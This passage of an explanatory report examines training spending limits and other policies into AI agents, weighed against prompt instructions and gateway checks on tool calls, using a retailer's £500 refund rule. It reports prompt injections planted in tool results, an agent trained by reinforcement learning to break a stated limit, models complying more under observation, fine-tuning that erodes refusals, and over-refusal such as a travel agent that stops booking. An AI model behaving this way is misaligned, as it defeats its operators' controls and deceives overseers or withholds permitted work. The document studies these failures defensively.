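The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, is a more promising place to look for restrictions. In June 2026 it announced that it was developing a healthcare model with Microsoft. Mayo is contributing clinical expertise and de-identified patient data, and Microsoft is contributing engineers and computing. HLTH's *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic Partner to Develop Frontier AI Model for Healthcare* (2026) reports that Mayo will own the model. Depending on the contract, ownership could protect the model from the retirement dates that a provider sets for ordinary custom variants.

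Mayo Clinic says that healthcare AI needs rigorous governance and testing in real use, and it will deploy the model first in its own clinical environment. These precautions concern where Mayo uses the model and who watches the results. A restriction in the weights would, for example, make the model refuse to suggest a dose above a set maximum or send every suspected stroke to a doctor. Mayo and Microsoft may well train in such rules before they finish, but so far they have presented the project as a way to give a model deeper medical knowledge.

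### A government model that refuses less

Only one of the twenty cases, Anthropic's models for American national security agencies, has a published change to what a model declines to do, and that change makes the model less restrictive. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists among its improvements that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

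Anthropic built the Claude Gov models itself, using feedback from its government customers. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes the head of Anthropic's public-sector business calling them "custom-built" for these customers. The models understand intelligence and defence documents better, have stronger language skills and refuse less, though Anthropic gives no figure for the drop in refusals. Anthropic says it tested them for safety as rigorously as its other models.

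The request is easy to understand. A general model should be cautious with a document marked secret, because the user may have stolen it. But the same caution stops an analyst with the right clearance from doing ordinary work. The agencies already control who can see the document, so they lose little if the model stops applying a cruder control of its own.

Claude Gov shows that an important customer can get a developer to change how readily its model refuses requests. Anthropic could presumably also make a model refuse more, which would raise fewer safety objections. But a retailer has less influence over a developer than a national security agency does, and would have to use the ordinary services.

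The AWS scheme for adjusting Nova's content moderation also serves customers who find a model too restrictive. This is probably because customers notice when a model is too restrictive sooner than when it is too permissive. Staff complain within days if a model refuses legitimate work, but a company may not discover until the end of the quarter that its model is slightly too willing to pay refunds. By then, the company is more likely to add a check to the payment system than to start a training project.

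### Why restrictions might not appear in public

A bank that had trained its agent to refuse certain transfers would have good reasons not to publicize it. Fraudsters would learn which requests to disguise, and even a low failure rate would show customers and regulators that the agent sometimes fails. A hospital or an insurer would have similar concerns, and its contract with the vendor might also forbid publication.

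Larger projects may also include restrictions that aren't publicized. EY's tax agent could have learned to refer certain questions to a partner, and SK Telecom's model could have learned when to transfer a call. Even then, a press release would emphasize accuracy and satisfaction because they are easier to sell.

Twenty cases are also a small fraction of the total. Microsoft alone has counted hundreds of customers running fine-tuned versions of just two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If even a few dozen of them had trained in restrictions, the practice would be fairly common, and the vendors' pages might not mention any of them.

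Still, the lack of public examples is weak evidence that the practice is unusual. Microsoft advertises "policy-compliant outputs" as a benefit of fine-tuning, and a named bank whose agent had stopped exceeding its authority would illustrate that benefit much better than a faster property search. Vendors have found customers willing to be quoted even in careful professions such as law, medicine and tax. If many of their customers had successfully trained restrictions, at least one would probably have agreed to a vague public statement about it.

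The retailer therefore has no comparable project from which to learn how many cases it takes to train a payment limit, or how often the trained agent still breaks it. It can still copy Ambience's method of testing a model against trained people, or Reddit's practice of reporting the two kinds of mistake separately.

A case study could be useful without including details that help fraudsters. A bank could keep the rule secret and still report, for example, that its agent broke it in 40 of 1,000 difficult conversations with written instructions alone and in 3 of 1,000 after training. It would also have to report how many legitimate requests the agent wrongly refused before and after training.

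## How well a trained restriction holds

Researchers, unlike the companies in the case studies, have measured how often trained models break a rule, mostly using small open-weight models. In their experiments, training often cut violations by about three-quarters but typically left failure rates of 2% to 17%. Training that works this well would be useful for many rules, but those failure rates are far too high for a payment limit with no other safeguard.

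### Adapters made to order

A retailer with ten policies that can each be on or off, depending on the country or the type of customer, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Training a separate variant for each is impractical. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, instead train one network that reads a set of policies and produces a LoRA adapter to match. It works in four steps:

1. An existing embedding model turns the written description of each policy into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
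2. Attention layers combine these vectors into one. The operator can mask any policy, which leaves it out of the combination.
3. A small network turns the combined vector into the two thin tables, A and B, of an adapter. Every layer of the reasoning model gets the same pair.
4. The software adds BA to the reasoning model's frozen weights, and the model answers without seeing any policy text.

Only the attention layers and the small network change during training. For each harmful request, the researchers collect four answers from the reasoning model as training data: one written with the relevant policy in the instructions, one with no policies, one with all of them, and one with all except the relevant policy. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the network to produce adapters that reproduce the answer matching the mask. Preference tuning then strengthens the distinction by treating the answer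 written with the privacy policy as better when that policy is on and worse when it is off.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The table shows how often another model, Llama 3 Guard, rated their answers to held-out harmful requests as safe.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No added policies | 70.8% | 80.0% |
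| Policies in the instructions | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary training on the policies | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% |

On the larger model, that means 24 unsafe answers per 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 64 when the policies are in the instructions. But the policies cover general harms such as violence and privacy violations, which the base model already handles fairly well, while a company's refund limit would be new to it. The safety rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, since a model that refused every request would score 100%.

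The retailer would need access to the model's weights to use this method, so it would have to run an open-weight model itself. It would also have to protect the mask, because a programmer could switch off a rule by setting the mask incorrectly.

### Company policies as training material

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a business would want. The team, from Amazon and the University of Illinois, generated fictional policy documents with tasks that an agent completes by calling tools, and varied how deeply the conditions were nested. For example, "Refer refunds above £500" has one condition, while "Refer refunds above £500, or above £800 for gold customers unless the item was on sale" has three levels.

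They trained two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, to do the tasks without the document. The instructions contained only an identifier for the policy, which other software would have to supply in real use. One recipe was supervised fine-tuning on up to 30,000 worked examples. The other first trained the model on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it and simulated scenarios, and then on the same examples. These are the success rates with all 30,000 examples:

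| Model | Levels of conditions | Policy in the instructions | Examples only | Policy material, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Training greatly improved the model that was bad at following a policy in its instructions, but made the better instruction-follower slightly worse. Most buyers would start from a capable model, so the Qwen3 rows are probably the better guide. The success rates are for whole tasks, so a failure could be a miscalculated fee rather than a forbidden action.

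The method also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 examples and no policy material, Qwen3-32B succeeded in at most 3% of tasks at every level. The retailer has only a few hundred cases, although its single rule is much simpler than these documents.

The training did little harm to general ability. Qwen3-32B's score on a standard instruction-following test fell from 44% to 43%. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, the success rate was 27.0% with the policy in the instructions, 23.5% after training on examples alone and 28.7% after the fuller recipe. Those percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes in 115 tasks, so the gain over plain instructions may be only two tasks. All the results come from single training runs.

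Reinforcement learning seems to help with complicated rules. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the previous one, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to apply policies to images. Some policies were decision trees six layers deep. On the text version of these decision trees, accuracy was 13.2% with the policy in the instructions, 17.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 77.8% after a three-stage process ending in reinforcement learning. On a set of rules about which tool to call, the best version of the process reached 81.1%, up from 21.5% with the rules in the instructions.

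Wang and colleagues sampled half the answers with the policy shown to the model and half without it, so that the model had some correct answers to learn from. They scored all the answers together, but trained the model to give the good ones without seeing the policy. A retailer whose agent almost never refers a large refund without being told to could use the same method if it controlled the training software.

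Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model given the policies only in its instructions, beat the trained Qwen model on the text decision trees, scoring 90.1%. The Qwen model did better on trees illustrated with pictures (85.0% against 77.8%) and on the tool rules (81.1% against 56.0%).

The simpler training methods damaged general reasoning when the dataset was small, as it was for the tool rules, because the model overfitted to the few examples. The three-stage process largely avoided this damage.

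### Requests unlike the training cases

The retailer can write cases about sofas and televisions but can't anticipate everything a shopper will type. The most useful evidence on unfamiliar requests comes from *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), a preprint by a single author at a company. Yu trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B for simulated banking, travel and office work, and tested it with instructions planted in the text its tools returned, such as a request inside a document to send money.

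A program compiled from a written security policy checked every tool call, and Yu used the results to build 113 preference pairs. Each pair had a better run that finished the task without a forbidden call and a worse run that contained one. Yu cut off the worse run just after the forbidden call so that the training signal would focus on that call.

Preference tuning on pairs in which the worse run broke a rule cut the share of runs with a forbidden call on held-out tasks from 37.2% to 10.3%. When the worse runs were failures that broke no rule, the share fell only to 31.9%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the examples of violations, not from preference tuning itself. The retailer's preference pairs should include runs in which the agent pays out £620, not just runs in which it is unhelpful.

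The training carried over to unfamiliar material fairly well. With a style of planted instruction that Yu hadn't used in training, the share of runs with forbidden calls fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. On a set of tasks left out of training, along with their rules, the agent still made forbidden calls in 16.7% of runs, down from 34.8%. That was within 2.6 percentage points of the rate for a model trained on those tasks, so the agent had apparently learned something more general than a list of cases.

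The same program chose the training examples and measured the results, so if it misread the policy, the test would count the same misreading by the model as compliance. Yu acknowledges that three of the program's rules differ from the written clauses they are meant to enforce.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested another unfamiliar condition by switching off pairs of policies that had never been off together in training. On the 7B model, switching off misinformation and privacy cut references to those policies in the model's reasoning by 77% and 52%, while references to the sexual-content policy changed by only 3%. But when they switched off privacy and sexual content, references to misinformation changed by 34%, although that policy was still on. References in reasoning are only a rough guide to conduct, but a buyer who changes one trained rule should still retest the others.

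### Long tasks with tools

An agent that works through many steps has more opportunities to break a rule, and sometimes a reason to. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks in which an agent can gain by breaking a stated limit. In one, the agent completes computing jobs and is told to stay within a limit on calls to an outside service. Extra calls let it complete more work, and the software doesn't block them.

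Shen used reinforcement learning to train an agent, Qwen3.5-4B, rewarding it for the amount of work it completed. The instructions stated a limit throughout, but the agent learned to ignore it. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks let the agent complete more work by breaking the limit. After 128 updates, it did so in 97.9% of runs on a resource task.

A retailer could easily do the same thing by accident. If it kept the £500 rule in the instructions but ran reinforcement fine-tuning to raise customer satisfaction, the agent might learn to ignore the rule because shoppers are more satisfied when they get their money.

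The remedy Shen tested is a penalty for any violation during the run:

reward = task reward − λ × violation

Here violation is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point, even if it later corrected the mistake, and 0 otherwise. λ is the size of the penalty, which must be larger than the extra reward the agent can get by breaking a rule. Suppose paying an £800 refund earns 1.0 for satisfaction and the best possible referral earns 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the refund still scores 0.5, more than the referral. With λ = 1, the value Shen used, the refund scores 0 and the referral scores higher.

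Shen then tried agents on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the requirements for evidence and approval changed during the work. An agent trained only on task reward completed the work without breaking a rule in 53.1% of runs. An agent trained with the penalty on the resource tasks did so in 89.1%. Both agents did all the required work, so the improvement did not reduce productivity. However, about 11% of the penalised agent's runs still included a violation.

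Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to cheat only partly corrected the behavior, so it is better to include the penalty from the start. Shen's agents had the rules in their instructions during every test. The experiment trained them to respect stated limits but did not test whether they would remember a limit left out of their instructions.

Few of these tests include a shopper who argues for twenty messages. Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced the conversations in τ-bench with single complete requests to avoid errors from the simulated customer, so their test leaves out the back-and-forth, which is the hardest part of a refund agent's job.

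### Later instructions, from shoppers and from the owner

A trained restriction has to hold against some later instructions but allow others to change it. The agent should ignore a shopper's claim that the manager has already approved the £800, but obey the retailer when it lowers the limit to £400 for January.

Training can help with the first task. In Yu's tests, planted instructions achieved their goal in 12.4% of runs before training and 0.5% afterwards.

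Getting a trained model to follow changed rules is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this on the most deeply nested policies by putting the changed rules in the instructions of their trained Qwen3-32B agents. An untrained model with the policy in its instructions succeeded 53% of the time. When part of the policy changed, agents trained on examples alone scored 0%, however many examples they had learned from. Agents trained with the fuller recipe reached at most 25%, and at most 8% when the whole policy changed.

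The agents also became worse at answering questions about their own policy with more training examples. Their score fell from 59 to 13 out of 100, compared with 76 for the untrained model reading the document. They seem to have memorised how to do the tasks but forgotten the rules behind them.

Reinforcement learning produced more adaptable behaviour. Wang and colleagues also changed the rules after training, and accuracy fell from 77.8% to 59.4% on the text decision trees and from 81.1% to 63.0% on tool rules, but did not collapse. Shen likewise found that agents trained with the penalty used wider permissions when the instructions granted them. The models and tasks differ too much to credit reinforcement learning alone, but a retailer that expects to change its limit should be wary of training only on examples.

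It could also train the agent to obey whatever limit the instructions state, using cases with limits of £300, £500 and £900. The agent would then be easier to update, but it would depend on the instructions to state the limit.

Repeating a trained rule in the instructions can make a model less accurate. When Wang and colleagues put the original policy back into one trained model's instructions, its accuracy on the text decision trees fell from 65.9% to 35.2%. The model had learned to work without the policy, and adding it back probably disrupted the reasoning it had learned. A retailer that wants the rule in both places should train and test the agent that way.

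### Refusing too much

In Yu's results, training over-restricted the travel agent, which stopped making bookings. Its success on tasks that required it to book or change something fell from 64.3% to 0.0%. On office tasks of the same kind, success rose from 12.9% to 23.7%, and in banking it stayed at 25.0%. The combined figure barely changed, from 21.5% to 21.1%, so the failure in travel was not visible from the average alone.

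Yu concludes that the training signal is most informative when a guarded action appears in both permitted and forbidden contexts. This is another reason for the retailer to include plenty of £80 kettles. The retailer should also report needless referrals separately for each department and type of request.

Safety training has the same problem more generally. *CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a more controlled form of preference tuning, reports that every safety-trained model it compared often refused harmless requests that looked suspicious. The model trained with its method refused more of them than the one trained with ordinary DPO.

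### Damage to the safeguards already there

A buyer's training can also weaken safety behaviour that the developer put into the base model, even when the buyer's data is harmless. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write SQL database queries. Its score on that task rose from 97.5 to 100, but the share of harmful requests it answered also rose, from 0 to 12.4%.

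Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how the damage grows with the length of training. These are the shares of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after several passes through a harmless dataset:

| Training data | Before training | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
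| Database queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |

The two papers have several authors in common, so neither independently confirms the other. *Safety at One Shot* reports 18.5% for apparently the same model and database queries, which suggests the size of the effect depends heavily on the details of training.

Each batch of training data moves the model's weights in some direction, called a gradient. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared the directions that teach a task with those that preserve refusals. The safety gradient is more concentrated than the task gradients. In Llama, its ten strongest directions account for 85% of it, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for database queries. The task updates mostly point somewhat against the safety directions, so training on a task gradually undoes the safety training, and more passes undo more of it.

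Their repair removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety. Suppose a model had only two weights. Let s = (1, 0) be the direction that preserves refusals and u = (−0.6, 0.8) the update that the task calls for. Multiplying them term by term and adding gives u·s = −0.6, and the negative sign indicates a conflict. The method then subtracts the conflicting part:

u − (u·s)s = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

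The corrected update keeps the part that helps the task and no longer pushes against refusals. If u·s is positive, the method doesn't change the update. In a real model, it corrects whole tables of weights, removing about ten directions at a time. It estimates the safety direction from a single example of a refusal.

After five passes through the database queries, the repaired Llama answered none of the harmful test requests. It scored 98.0% on the task, compared with 98.3% without the repair. By the researchers' formula, each step takes about 16% more computation ((64 + 10) / 64 ≈ 1.16).

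Customers of OpenAI or Microsoft can't use this repair, because the provider's software calculates the updates. But they could copy the one in *Safety at One Shot*, which is a short extra round of training on a single harmful question and a refusal. Zhang, He and colleagues compared it with other repairs on Llama-2-7B, again after training on database queries:

| Repair | Harmful requests answered | Task score | Extra GPU hours |
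|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Alternate between safety data and task data | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Prune the weights that seem harmful | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| Train refusals with a secret trigger phrase | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Reset some weights to their old values | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| Adjust training fragment by fragment, using a safety signal | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Train on one refusal | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

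On GPT-4.1, the repair used ten examples because that is the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. The share of harmful requests the model answered returned to 0, and its task score fell from 100 to 99.8. The repair is cheap enough for any buyer to try. However, its inventors also ran the comparison, and the task score doesn't measure whether the model started refusing more harmless requests.

None of these studies tested whether later training weakens a company's own rule in the same way. Restoring a model's refusal of harmful questions wouldn't necessarily restore a different behaviour, such as referring refund requests, and the repair could disrupt that behaviour too.

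### How much 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000 requests above £500 in testing and refers all of them. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.0030

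So the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate value for this upper limit. At 0.3%, the agent would wrongly pay 300 refunds in every 100,000 requests above the limit for refunds. If these averaged £800, that would be £240,000 paid without staff approval. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests without a failure are too few to show it.

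| Violations found | Tests | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Violations this allows in 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 990 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.47% | 470 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

To support a claim of no more than ten violations in 100,000, the retailer needs about 30,000 tests with no violations. A program can generate that many conversations, but making them independent is hard. If the retailer writes 50 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 20 times, it has 1,000 tests that may succeed or fail in groups. In the worst case they count as only 50 tests, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises to 5.8%.

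The failure rate also depends on whether one test is a single request or a series of requests from the same shopper. Suppose the agent has a 0.3% chance of giving in each time a shopper asks. If a shopper asks ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance that the agent gives in at least once is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%.

### Why live use may be worse

The calculation is reliable only if live requests resemble the test requests, and shoppers who want money have a reason to try different ones. Someone who finds a phrase that gets past the restriction can reuse it and post it online, so a weakness that appeared once in 10,000 test conversations could become common within a week.

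A live request can also involve several rules at once. A shopper might ask for a refund above the limit on an item they received as a gift, and also ask for the buyer's address. For *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional companies and wrote requests that each involved several of a company's policies. Across nine models, the error rate was 33.1%. The researchers note that existing tests usually cover one policy at a time. A retailer that tests only its £500 rule would miss these mistakes.

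A model may also behave differently when it expects someone to check. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to follow a policy more closely under oversight. Test conversations should therefore look as much like ordinary traffic as possible.

Finally, the agent's surroundings change. A new returns system might report amounts in pence, or new instructions might describe the agent as "generous". The weights stay the same, but the test results no longer apply to the system shoppers are using.

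### What to tell an auditor

The retailer could not truthfully tell an auditor that its agent is unable to pay a refund above £500. Training has made that behaviour less likely, and only testing can show how much less. With invented figures, an honest statement might read:

> We trained this variant to refer refunds above £500 to staff. In October we tested it on 1,000 separately written requests above the limit, none used in training. It paid none, so we are 95% confident its failure rate on requests of this kind is below 0.3%. In 500 further conversations with persistent testers it paid four, which puts the rate there below about 1.8%. It needlessly referred 14 of 1,000 smaller refunds. We have not tested it in languages other than English.

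The separate figures matter because a single compliance score would hide the difference between ordinary and persistent shoppers. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, propose a similar approach for regulated companies. Their suite uses a company's written policy to produce a four-part profile: how far the system meets its obligations, weighted by severity; how much of that compliance remains as pressure increases; whether each rule holds when the request is reworded; and tendencies such as over-refusal.

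The auditor would also need the variant's identifier, the exact instructions and tools used in the test, and a sample of the conversations. The retailer should disclose whether the same grader scored the training and the test. If the retailer has trained the variant again since October, even on something unrelated to refunds, it has to repeat the test before making the same statement.

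## Trained restrictions compared with instructions and outside controls

A check on the tool call is the best way to enforce a fixed payment limit, because it can block a wrong payment after the model has issued the call. Training is more useful for doubtful payments below the limit, where a manager would use judgement and software has no clear condition to test.

| | Instructions | Trained restriction | Check on the tool call |
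|---|---|---|---|
| If the model tries to pay £800 | The money goes out | The money goes out | The check refuses the payment |
| Changing £500 to £400 | Minutes | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Main cost | Extra text in every request | Training, testing and hosting, repeated for each base model | Setting up and maintaining the software |
| Evidence for an auditor | The wording and test results | Test results | The rule itself and a log of its decisions |
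| If the base model changes | The text carries over but needs new tests | The restriction is lost | The check carries over |
| Cases that need judgement | Good, if the model follows the guidance | Good, if managers agree on the training cases | Poor |

To lower its limit, the retailer edits one number in the instructions or the check. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* says each deployment of a check takes two to three minutes. With a trained restriction, the retailer has to correct the answer in every training case between £400 and £500, train again and repeat its tests. Constellation Research's *AWS adds doubles down on customizing, fine tuning AI models, agents* reports that AWS's SageMaker service can customise a model "in days instead of months". The agent would apply the old limit in the meantime.

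The cost of instructions depends on their length. Wang and colleagues estimate that the policies in commercial assistants run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical user's question has 50 to 200. A company that sends a 10,000-token policy with a million requests a month, at $0.50 per million tokens, would pay $5,000 a month for the policy, before any discount for repeated text. The retailer's sentence about refunds is about a dozen tokens and would cost about $6 a month at the same volume and price, so saving money on prompts is no reason to train in the £500 rule.

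### How AgentCore checks a refund

Amazon's tool for this kind of outside control is Policy in Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available on 3 March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security and compliance teams can set the rules without changing the agent's code. The check happens in a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and its tools. An £800 refund request would go through these steps:

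1. The agent asks the gateway which tools it can use. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny.
2. The shopper asks for the money, and the model writes a call to the refund tool with the amount 800.
3. The gateway intercepts the call and compares the user, the tool and the amount with the rules.
4. No rule permits a refund that large, so the policy engine denies the call. It would also deny a call that one rule permitted and another forbade.
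5. The refund software never receives the denied call, and the engine records the decision in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

AWS's tutorial uses a refund tool with a limit of $1,000. In its two test calls, the engine allows a refund of $500 and refuses one of $2,000.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a business should treat the model as untrusted, because attackers or the model's own errors can defeat both instructions and training. It also describes software that shows whether an edit makes the rules stricter or looser. In one example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The edit looks stricter, but it allows a bulk discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule would have blocked. Nobody can run a comparable analysis on two sets of model weights.

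The policy engine can still correctly enforce a rule that was written incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its condition again blocks a refund of exactly $500.

A rule is also only as reliable as the facts it uses. AWS notes that in one of its examples the customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. Taking the amount from the tool call is harmless for a refund limit, since a model that understates the amount also refunds less. But another AWS example blocks refunds more than 90 days after purchase and reads the order date from the tool call. A model that supplied a later date, by mistake or because a shopper persuaded it to, would get around the rule. The retailer's refund software should look up the date itself.

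The gateway also checks only the calls that pass through it. If the agent has a password for the payment system, it can pay £800 without the policy engine receiving the request.

### The case for training

Microsoft recommends RFT where a company's decision rules are highly specific and "cannot be easily captured through static prompts". It also recommends RFT for internal procedures that differ from industry norms, such as longer deadlines or different compliance thresholds, and for decisions with many subcases. Its example of a wealth adviser whose model learns to use the ratio of a client's net worth to their available funds is fictional, so it is not evidence that the method works.

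AWS makes a different argument, about efficiency. Constellation Research quotes Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of agentic AI, saying that off-the-shelf models have broad intelligence but aren't always the most efficient. He lists cost, response time, scale and the ability to improve quickly as reasons to customise. A model that has learned a long policy doesn't need it in every prompt. In experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues, training a policy into the model shortened the prompt by up to 97.3%. The reduction was 34.8% on τ-bench, where the policy was a smaller part of the input.

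The strongest reason for a cautious buyer to train a restriction into a model is that some restrictions require judgement. Suppose a shopper wants £480 back for a sofa that they say arrived damaged, but the photograph shows a different fabric and the shopper has twice changed the delivery date they gave. An experienced manager would want to review the claim. The retailer could write a check for each of these signs, but it could never list them all, and many honest shoppers also get dates wrong. Training on a few hundred cases that managers have already decided could teach a model to weigh the signs together as they do.

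Training on those cases would improve on good written instructions only if the managers can recognise a suspicious claim more easily than they can describe one. A capable general model may already act sensibly on a paragraph that asks it to refer claims with conflicting details. The retailer should therefore compare training with the best instructions it can write, rather than the one sentence it started with.

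### Measurements of instructions and training

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AWS's research laboratory, measured how well a recent general model follows policies in its instructions. The tests used simulated business software and policies from ten families, including limits on amounts, restricted hours and approval by two people. Another model wrote requests meant to make an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 break a policy. Every violation used a tool the agent was allowed to use, like the retailer's refund tool, so a list of banned tools would have caught none of them.

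The researchers also trained a guard, a separate model that reads the policy and each proposed call and can block it. The agent in front of the guard had no policy in its instructions. The main test had 535 requests meant to cause a violation and 535 legitimate ones:

| Set-up | Violating requests that succeeded | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no policy | 98.5% | 0.0% |
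| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard (Qwen3-14B) before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Guard after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The instructions prevented all but about one in seven violations. Training cut the guard's failures by more than half but also doubled its needless refusals. On types of scenarios left out of the training data, the trained guard let 7.9% of violations through.

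The trained guard is a control outside the agent, but it gives no firmer guarantee than any other trained model. Shang and colleagues present it as a way to enforce policies that nobody has turned into code, and say that where complete executable checks exist, they can be used directly. They didn't compare the guard with such checks. The £500 limit can be enforced with one line of code, so a guard that misses 8% of violations would be a poor substitute.

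Using instructions and a guard together should reduce failures further. If the two failed independently, about 1.2% of the violating requests would succeed (0.148 × 0.082). The real figure is probably higher, because the calls that get past a well-instructed agent are likely to be the hardest for a guard to recognise.

Newer general models follow instructions better, which is the reason OpenAI gave for closing its fine-tuning service. Wang and colleagues found that, with the policy in the instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right tool in 42.5% of cases and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 60.4%. Accuracy rose by nearly five percentage points on the most complicated text decision trees but barely changed on trees illustrated with pictures.

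Models can still fail to follow instructions when a policy is complex. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B policies with three levels of conditions. It succeeded 68% of the time when the policy covered three tasks and 11% when it covered twelve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 64% to zero. Both models are old now, and current ones would presumably do better, but a company with a long, complicated policy has more reason to consider training than a retailer with one limit.

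Neither method can supply a fact the agent lacks. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents whose instructions contained an organisation's general rules but not the facts needed to apply them. Adding the rules reduced violations in risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300 (41%). Similarly, training a refund agent on the £500 rule wouldn't reveal yesterday's £310 payment on the same television.

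In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used one set of rules both to train an agent and to block its tool calls. The tasks were synthetic, and the rules covered which tools to call and in what order. The compliance score was the weighted share of rules the agent followed. Reinforcement learning raised the compliance score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%.

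They also tested seven larger models without training them. When software blocked a bad call and sent a warning, compliance rose for five of the seven. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 0.596 to 0.867, a bigger gain than the small model got from training. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a retailer should test a clear refusal message before paying for a training run. The message matters in this set-up because the software lets a blocked call through if the agent repeats it, which a payment limit must not do.

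### A hard limit, a trained agent and a log

The retailer can use each method for the part of the problem that suits it.

The refund software applies the limit by adding the requested amount to everything already paid on the order. If the total is £500 or less, it can pay. Otherwise it creates a referral and waits for approval. A staff member has to approve it from their own login, because the model could fill in an "approved" field if the tool call had one.

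The order's refund total belongs in the retailer's own records, because Dogwood's running total covers only one session and a shopper could ask for £310 on Monday and another £310 on Tuesday. The gateway can still refuse single refunds above £500 as a second check in case someone breaks the first.

The retailer trains the agent to handle doubtful refunds of £500 or less. Managers label a few hundred past cases as "pay", "ask for evidence" or "refer", and the retailer drops any case on which they disagree. A mistake on these refunds can cost at most £500 per order.

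The retailer logs every proposed refund, the variant that proposed it, the check's decision and what staff later decided. An auditor can use the log to confirm that every payment above £500 was approved. The retailer can also turn blocked refunds and overturned decisions into new training and test cases.

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 300 are for more than £500, 700 are for less but doubtful, and the other 9,000 are straightforward. Suppose also that a wrong payment in a doubtful case costs £150 on average and a needless referral costs £4 of staff time.

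| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to pay above £500 without approval | 15 | 3 |
| Such payments that go out | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong payments in doubtful cases | 140 (£21,000) | 56 (£8,400) |
| Needless referrals of straightforward refunds | 90 (£360) | 270 (£1,080) |
| Monthly cost of these mistakes | £21,360 | £9,480 |

In this example, training saves £11,880 a month, all of it on refunds below the limit. Only the refund software guarantees that no refund exceeds the limit. If the retailer removed that check and relied on the trained agent, three payments of perhaps £800 each would go out every month.

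But the check doesn't limit the total loss. If 200 people each got £499 with the same false story, the retailer would lose £99,800 without breaking its rule once. It could add a daily limit to the software and have staff approve every refund once that limit is reached. It shouldn't just lower the limit on each refund to £50, because staff would then receive thousands of requests a month. AWS warns that relying mainly on human approval can cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

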